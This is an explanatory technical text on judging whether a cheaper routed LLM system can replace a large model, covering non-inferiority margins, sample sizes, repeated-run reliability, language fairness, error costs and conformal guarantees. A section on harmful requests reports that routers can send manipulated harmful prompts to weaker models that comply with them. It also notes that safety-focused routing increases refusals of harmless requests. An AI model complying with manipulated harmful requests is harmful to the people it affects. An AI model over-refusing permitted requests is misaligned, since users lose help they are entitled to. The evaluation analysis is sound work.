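A live run gives a routed system's real success rate, and the operator then has to decide whether that rate is good enough to replace the large model. Saying that the small model "can stand in" may mean any of three things, and each needs its own evidence:

- Equal average success: over all tasks together, the routed system succeeds about as often as the large model.
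- Equal success on each kind of case: the match also holds for every language, customer group and type of task.
- No new serious failures: the routed system doesn't make harmful or irreversible mistakes that the large model would have avoided.

A Pareto plot shows one average per system, so it is evidence only for equal average success.

### The largest acceptable loss

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) warns against the common mistake of treating "no statistically significant difference" as proof that two systems are equally good, because a test with too few tasks can miss a real difference. For example, if the large model solves eight of ten tasks and the routed system solves five, the difference isn't significant, but it is too large to treat the two as equal.

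Medical researchers have this problem when they compare a standard treatment with a cheaper or gentler one. Before seeing any results, they choose a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss they are willing to tolerate. They accept the new treatment only if the confidence interval for the difference rules out a loss that large. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) describes CAP-IT, a trial of lower doses and shorter courses of amoxicillin for children with pneumonia. Its margin was 8 percentage points. The difference was 0.1 points, with a 90% interval from −3.8 to +3.9, so the gentler treatment passed, though it would have failed with a margin of 3 points.

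For a router, the test is

lower limit of (routed system's success rate − large model's success rate) > −margin

The margin should reflect how serious a failure is. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) uses 2 points for comparisons of accuracy and recommends a smaller margin where a wrong action is much worse than a review. But small margins need a lot of data. *CoVeR* (2026) tests a router that decides when a document-searching agent should call a checking model. The router passed at a margin of 2 points, but the result at 1 point on HotpotQA was inconclusive because the test was too small to detect such a slight loss.

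The choice of margin can decide the result. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) tests whether compressed code models stay within 3 percentage points of better-preserved versions, or about 16 of its 542 tasks. The model with 3 billion parameters passed easily, but the models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion each had a p-value of 0.051, just over the usual limit of 0.05. Those two could have passed with a slightly wider margin, so researchers have to fix the margin before they see the data.

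### What 400 tasks can rule out

On the household tasks in ALFWorld, ReDAct's guided agent solved 323 of 400 and GPT-5.2 alone solved 313, or 80.8% against 78.3%. If the two runs are treated as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.8075 × 0.1925 ÷ 400 + 0.7825 × 0.2175 ÷ 400) = 0.0285

or 2.85 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is 2.5 ± 1.96 × 2.85, which runs from −3.1 to +8.1 points.

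The guided agent therefore passes with a margin of 5 points. With a margin of 3 points, it passes on a 90% interval (lower limit −2.2), the kind CAP-IT used, but narrowly fails on a 95% interval. With a margin of 1 or 2 points, it fails on both intervals. The best guess is still that the guided agent is slightly better than GPT-5.2, but we can't rule out that it is 2 points worse.

Piatrashyn and colleagues estimated a standard deviation for each success rate by resampling. They report 1.1 points for the guided agent, but 323 successes in 400 tasks imply about 2.0, so an interval based on their figure would be too narrow. Their other ALFWorld standard deviations go up to 2.9 points for similar success rates, so they may have drawn too few resamples for stable estimates.

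If both agents attempted the same 400 tasks, a paired comparison could give a narrower interval, because only tasks that one agent solved and the other didn't would affect the difference. If the guided agent alone solved 30 tasks and GPT-5.2 alone solved 20, the interval would be −1.0 to +6.0 percentage points. If those counts were 80 and 70, it would be −3.5 to +8.5. The published totals don't include these counts, so a reader can't tell which interval is right.

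When success rates are high, it helps to count failures instead. In the MiniGrid mazes, the guided agent failed five times as often as GPT-5.2, although their success rates of 95% and 99% look close. That ratio is uncertain because GPT-5.2 failed only twice, and its 95% interval runs from just above 1 to more than 40.

### How many tasks a narrow margin needs

The number of test tasks per system depends on the margin and on the success rate p. Suppose the operator accepts a 5% chance of passing a router whose loss equals the margin, and wants an 80% chance of passing a router that is truly as good as the large model. Then

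tasks per system = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2p(1 − p) ÷ margin²

where 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the normal curve for 5% and 80%. For a one-point margin and a success rate near 95%, this is 6.18 × 0.095 ÷ 0.0001, or about 5,900 tasks.

| Success rate of both systems | 5-point margin | 2-point margin | 1-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 790 | 4,900 | 19,800 |
| 95% | 230 | 1,500 | 5,900 |

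Halving the margin quadruples the number of tasks needed. At a success rate of about 80%, ReDAct's 400 tasks are too few even for a 5-point margin at these standards. The guided agent passed at that margin only because it happened to score higher than GPT-5.2.

In ALFWorld the two agents together cost about 15 cents per task, so a test with 19,800 tasks would cost roughly $3,000. Finding that many different tasks is a bigger obstacle than the cost. Running both systems on the same tasks reduces the number needed, because the share of tasks on which exactly one system succeeds then replaces 2p(1 − p) in the formula. If that share is 4%, a one-point margin needs about 2,500 tasks.

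A fixed margin in percentage points also becomes too generous as success rates rise. If the large model fails 1% of the time, a one-point margin lets the small model fail twice as often. To rule out a doubling, an operator needs to test each system on about 12 ÷ (failure rate) tasks, which is 230 at a 5% failure rate, 1,200 at 1% and 12,400 at 0.1%.

### The same task twenty times

Most tests run each task once, but a business may have an agent do the same kind of job every day. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) presents Thinkingbox, a benchmark of 507 office tasks such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. Automatic checks inspect the records after each attempt and fail it if a change is wrong, missing or unwanted. The researchers ran 18 models 20 times on every task. They tested the models individually, without a router, but the question of whether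 a cheaper model can replace a more expensive one is the same.

The study ranks models by two costs. Cost per success is the total cost, including failed attempts, divided by the number of successful attempts. Cost per reliable task is the same total divided by the number of tasks the model passed in all 20 attempts.

| Model | Success rate | Tasks passed 20 times out of 20 | Cost per success | Cost per reliable task |
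|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 82 | $0.127 | $9.76 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | $0.131 | $6.80 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 37.7% | 16 | $0.142 | $33.98 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | $0.291 | $7.45 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | $0.475 | $13.30 |

Of the 18 models, GPT-5.6 Sol has the lowest cost per success but ranks third on cost per reliable task. Kimi-K2.6 falls from third to ninth, and GPT-6 Astra rises from eighth to second. Tasks that Astra always gets right account for 78% of its successes, compared with 39% for GPT-5.4. An operator could find out which tasks Astra handles and give it only those. GPT-5.4 succeeds more often overall, but its failures are harder to predict because they are spread over many tasks that it sometimes solves.

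GPT-5.4 looks like an excellent substitute for Claude Opus 5 on average success rate and cost, but not on consistency. Its success rate is only 1.1 points lower, well within the margin of error, and each success costs about a quarter as much. However, Opus 5 passed all 20 tries on nearly twice as many tasks. Results also varied by type of work. GPT-5.4 was 18 points better on hotel and travel bookings and 12 points worse on support for a consulting firm's staff, although the second gap is only about twice its standard error.

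Repeating tasks gives less information about the average than the number of runs suggests. Opus 5 made 10,140 attempts, 20 at each of 507 tasks. If the attempts were independent, the standard error would be 0.5 points. The actual standard error, which allows for the repeated attempts, is 1.9 points, hardly better than a single attempt at each task would give. Treating the attempts as independent would therefore make the confidence interval far too narrow. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) describes a non-inferiority test for a cheaper model on data grouped in this way.

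Retries can compensate for a model's unreliability only if something detects the failures. Qwen3.8-27B solved 89% of the tasks at least once in 20 tries, but only 52% of its individual attempts succeeded. Li and colleagues found that many failed attempts ended cleanly after valid changes to the records. A cascade that checks only for error messages or malformed commands would have accepted them.

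### Who gets the large model

Hossen and colleagues ranked English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu questions in a single list by the small model's confidence and sent the half with the lowest confidence to the large model. The share of questions sent differed by 3 to 30 percentage points between the most and least escalated languages, depending on the models and the benchmark. The table gives averages over the nine combinations of model pair and benchmark, and compares the single list with a rule that escalates half of the questions in each language.

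| Language | Share escalated from the single list | Accuracy with the single list | Accuracy with equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 44% | 61.1% | 62.5% |
| Hindi | 51% | 51.9% | 51.6% |
| Bangla | 53% | 49.1% | 48.5% |
| Urdu | 52% | 47.9% | 47.6% |

English got the least help on average and lost 1.35 points of accuracy compared with equal shares, while the other three languages gained 0.3 to 0.6. But Bangla got the least help in three of the nine combinations, and Urdu in one. Total accuracy did not differ significantly between the two rules in seven of the nine.

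Equal access to the large model widened the average accuracy gap between English and Urdu from 13.2 to 14.9 points, because English speakers already got the best answers and then got more help. No threshold setting achieves both equal access and equal accuracy, so an operator has to choose between them.

Showing that a router matches the large model in every language requires a separate test for each language. With 5,900 tasks per system in each language, a router that truly equals the large model has an 80% chance of passing each test. If there are four languages and the tests are independent, its chance of passing all four is 41% (0.8⁴). Raising that chance to 80% takes about 10,000 tasks per system in each language. The same calculation applies to customer groups and types of task, which is one reason published comparisons rarely report more than the overall average.

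### Harmful and manipulated requests

Routers that choose a model by how difficult a request seems can send harmful requests to the model least able to handle them, because these requests are often short and simply worded. Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2025), in *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, gave 50 harmful requests to several routers and counted how many reached the stronger model.

| Router | Harmful requests sent to the stronger model |
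|---|---|
| RouteLLM, matrix factorization | 4% |
| RouteLLM, BERT classifier | 8% |
| RouteLLM, Llama classifier | 48% |
| Random choice | 50% |
| Amazon Bedrock, Anthropic models | 10% |
| Amazon Bedrock, Meta models | 69% |

The matrix-factorization router sent nearly every simple coding and arithmetic question to the stronger model, GPT-4o, and nearly every harmful request to the weaker one, Mistral-7B. Mistral complied with all the harmful requests, whether plain or manipulated. GPT-4o refused all the plain ones but complied with 60% of those using the most effective manipulation. An operator who replaced GPT-4o with this router would have gone from refusing all the plain requests to answering almost all of them, and a test of math, code and general knowledge would not have revealed the problem.

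These models are old, and the sample is so small that 4% is two requests. The danger also depends on how reliably the smaller model refuses harmful requests. A low figure for the Anthropic router matters much less if the smaller Anthropic model refuses as reliably as the larger one, which an operator can check by giving the smaller model the harmful requests.

Some routers try to pick the model least likely to give a harmful answer. *False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) tested this approach on requests from categories that the router had not seen in training. Always using the model that had been safest on the training data gave harmful answers 23.0% of the time, and routing between two models lowered that rate by only 0.7 percentage points. In 91% of the two-model pools, the router used that same model for every request. Choosing models for safety alone can also lead to more refusals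 of harmless requests, since the safest of the 44 models refused them 1.6 times as often as the median model.

Bhatti and Vaddina also identify a bias against routers. LLMRouterBench compares its routers with the single model that did best on the test data, which no operator could know in advance. This made little difference when the training and test requests were alike, but on new categories the model chosen with hindsight gave harmful answers 4 to 11 points less often than the one an operator would have picked. The reference model in a non-inferiority test therefore also has to be chosen before the test begins.

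### What one bad error costs

A success rate counts every failure equally. In a hypothetical service with 100,000 requests a month, the large model costs 10 cents per request and a routed system costs 3 cents, and both succeed 95% of the time. An ordinary failure costs 50 cents to fix. A serious one, such as deleting a customer's records, costs $10,000. The large model has one serious failure a month, and the routed system has two.

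| | Large model only | Routed system |
|---|---|---|
| Inference cost | $10,000 | $3,000 |
| Ordinary failures | $2,500 | $2,500 |
| Serious failures | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Total | $22,500 | $25,500 |

One extra serious failure in 100,000 requests cancels a 70% saving on inference. A test of 400 tasks would almost certainly contain no serious failure by either system. When a test finds none in n tries, the highest failure rate p still compatible with that result at 95% confidence satisfies

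(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

which statisticians call the rule of three. Zero serious failures in 400 tasks leaves room for a rate of 0.75%, or 750 a month in this service. Bounding the rate at one in 100,000 would take 300,000 tasks without a serious failure.

Testing only the risky requests takes far less work. If 1% of requests involve deleting data or moving money, and no other request can cause a serious failure, then 3,000 risky test requests with no serious failures put an upper bound on the failure rate of one in 1,000 risky requests, or one in 100,000 requests overall. StepGate partly did this by counting wrong risky actions separately, but it covered only 52 actions.

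Most routers don't make this distinction at all. Moslem and Kelleher point out that most methods in their survey combine errors and cost into one score, which can't separate a wasteful but safe choice from a cheap and wrong one. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, propose stating the price of an error in dollars. The system with the lowest value of

inference cost + price of an error × error rate + price of a delay × delay

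is then the best for that use. In their tests, the large model alone usually beat a cascade once an error cost as little as 10 cents. There was one exception. A cascade with Llama 3.1 405B as the small model stayed ahead up to $10,000 per error, because that model's uncertainty was a good guide to its mistakes, even though it did poorly on its own.

They also estimate the price of an error in medical diagnosis at $333, based on an average malpractice payout of about $500,000 and the low chance that an error leads to a lawsuit. This counts only the doctor's legal risk, not the harm to the patient, so the true price is higher.

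The same method gives a break-even cost per failure for ReDAct, which saved 7.2 cents per ALFWorld task compared with GPT-5.2. In the worst case in the 95% interval, ReDAct's true success rate is 3.1 points lower than GPT-5.2's, and the saving is worthwhile only if a failure costs less than 0.072 ÷ 0.031, or about $2.30. If a failure costs $333, the saving covers only one extra failure in 4,600 tasks. At a success rate of 80%, ruling out a drop that small would take over 40 million tasks per system, so when errors are that expensive, no realistic test of average success can show that saving a few cents is worthwhile.

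### Thresholds with guarantees

A router can pass a test and still miss its requirements on new requests of the same kind. Hu, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Cheapest Feasible Router Fails*, measured how often this happens, using recorded model answers from 19 groups of tasks in RouterBench. Each router had to keep its error rate below a fixed limit and answer at least a fixed share of requests. The researchers chose routers on one part of the data and checked them on another.

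| Rule for choosing a router | Cases in which some router qualified | Chosen routers that then broke a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest that meets both limits | 92% | 32% |
| Cheapest on one sample, then checked on a second | 63% | 21% |
| Meets both limits with 5 points to spare | 88% | 7% |
| Meets both limits with 10 points to spare | 86% | 2% |
| Learn-then-Test | 78% | 0.1% |

Picking the cheapest router that passes the test favors routers that got lucky, and the chosen routers that broke a limit missed it by 3 points on average. Learn-then-Test replaces the simple check with a formal one. It tests each candidate threshold against an upper confidence bound on the risk and corrects for the number of candidates (*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, 2026). A fixed safety margin of 10 points did almost as well without any theory. Hu and colleagues' own method reduced broken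 limits to 0.7% but chose routers that cost more to run.

*Cut Costs, Not Accuracy* (Zeighami, Shankar and Parameswaran, 2025) presents BARGAIN, a method that provides a guarantee for a fixed set of documents. The operator can require, for example, that the final answers agree with the large model's on at least 90% of documents, with at most a 10% chance of missing that target. BARGAIN starts with a high confidence threshold and has the large model label a sample of the documents above it. If the small model agrees often enough on the sample, BARGAIN tries a lower threshold, and it stops at the first one that fails. SUPG, an earlier method that relies on a large-sample approximation, missed its target over 75% of the time in some tests where the allowed failure rate was 10%. BARGAIN also avoided up to 86% more large-model calls than SUPG.

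The guarantee covers agreement with the large model, not correctness. If the large model is correct on 95% of records, a system that agrees with it on 90% may be correct on as few as 85%. BARGAIN samples from the same records it will process, so the guarantee needs no assumption about future data, but it also doesn't extend to documents that arrive later.

*Conformal Cascade* (Dou, Lian and Li, 2026) uses conformal prediction to limit errors on a stream of new questions, based on a calibration set of questions with known answers. The small model answers each question 16 times. An answer's score is the share of the 16 that differ from it, so a common answer gets a low score. The operator chooses an error level α, such as 10%, and sets a threshold so that the correct answer scores at or below it on about 90% of the calibration questions. For a new question, the system keeps every answer that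 scores at or below the threshold. If exactly one remains, the system accepts it. Otherwise, it sends the question to the large model.

If a question gets ten answers of A, four of B, one of C and one of D, then A scores 0.375 and B scores 0.75. With a threshold of 0.5, only A remains, so the small model's answer is used. With a threshold of 0.8, A and B remain, so the question goes to the large model, which follows the same procedure with its own threshold.

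With two models, the chance that the system accepts a wrong answer in this way is at most 2α. The limit drops to α under a further assumption, which the researchers' measurements support but don't prove. On eight benchmarks with Llama models and α = 10%, the remaining answers left out the correct one 13.0% of the time on a set of medical questions, 12.4% on a set of science questions, and at most 10% on the other six. All eight rates were below the 2α limit of 20%.

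Four benchmarks, including the hard MMLU-Pro, had no such misses, but this result is weaker than it sounds. On MMLU-Pro, the small model typically couldn't eliminate any of the ten options, and the system escalated every question. A list of every option always includes the right one, but the guarantee doesn't cover which answer the system then picks. The system can also cost more than the large model alone. On the easier MMLU, it accepted 31% of the small model's answers but needed to accept 37% to break even, so it cost 2.86 units per question against 2.70 for the large model.

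The limit also applies only on average. A system that is right 90% of the time could be right on 95% of English questions and 70% of others, if English makes up four-fifths of the traffic. Dou and colleagues say their method gives no protection to subgroups and recommend calibrating separately for each one where the stakes are high. That would address unequal success rates across groups, but it requires a labeled sample for each group. A limit on the number of errors also ignores their severity, so a deleted database counts the same as a minor mistake.

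### When the traffic or the models change

The guarantees for streams of requests assume exchangeability, meaning that the calibration questions and the new ones could be shuffled together and no one could tell them apart. *RACER* (2026) limits how often a router picks a model that can't answer, but its guarantee holds only for requests from the same distribution as its calibration data. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026) makes the same assumption and adds checks that identify which stage of a cascade contributes too many errors, so an operator can repair that stage.

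Real traffic drifts from a router's training data, and the loss in accuracy depends on how far it drifts. *LLM Router* (2026) describes a router that reads a model's internal state. It lost 0.74 points of accuracy when the researchers trained it on science and engineering questions and tested it on humanities and social science. It lost 11.43 points when they removed all questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, from its training data. Moslem and Kelleher found that few of the methods in their survey had been tested this way.

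A cascade can respond to drift by escalating more requests to the large model, which raises the cost. In *RouteNLP*'s (2026) tests of such a system, a 20% shift to a new subject area lowered the quality score only from 0.971 to 0.958 but raised the cost by 56%. A rising cost is therefore an early warning of drift. *RouteNLP* recommends monitoring how many requests each model gets, how often each type of task escalates, and the quality of a regular sample of answers. Cost won't reveal when the small model is confidently wrong about the new requests, because the cascade doesn't escalate them.

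As with a change in traffic, the guarantee for a threshold fitted to one version of the small model doesn't carry over to the next, whose confidence scores may mean something different. The operator has to run the calibration questions through the new model and set the threshold again. BARGAIN's target is agreement with the large model's answers, so replacing the large model changes the target too.

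An operator can also repeat the non-inferiority test on live traffic. *Suitability Filter* (2025) describes a way to do this without knowing the right answers. A separate estimator predicts the chance that the model answered each request correctly, and the test checks whether the average predicted chance is lower on live requests than on the original test set by more than the margin. The method depends on the estimator staying calibrated on the new requests, and drift can also undermine that calibration.

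The more reliable check is to grade both systems' answers to a random sample of live requests. For a one-point margin at 95% success, each check needs up to 5,900 requests. At a dollar per graded answer, grading would cost up to $11,800, and the extra large-model calls would add up to $590 at 10 cents each. The hypothetical service above saves $7,000 a month on inference, so it would lose money if it ran this check every month. It would have to accept a wider margin or check only every few months.
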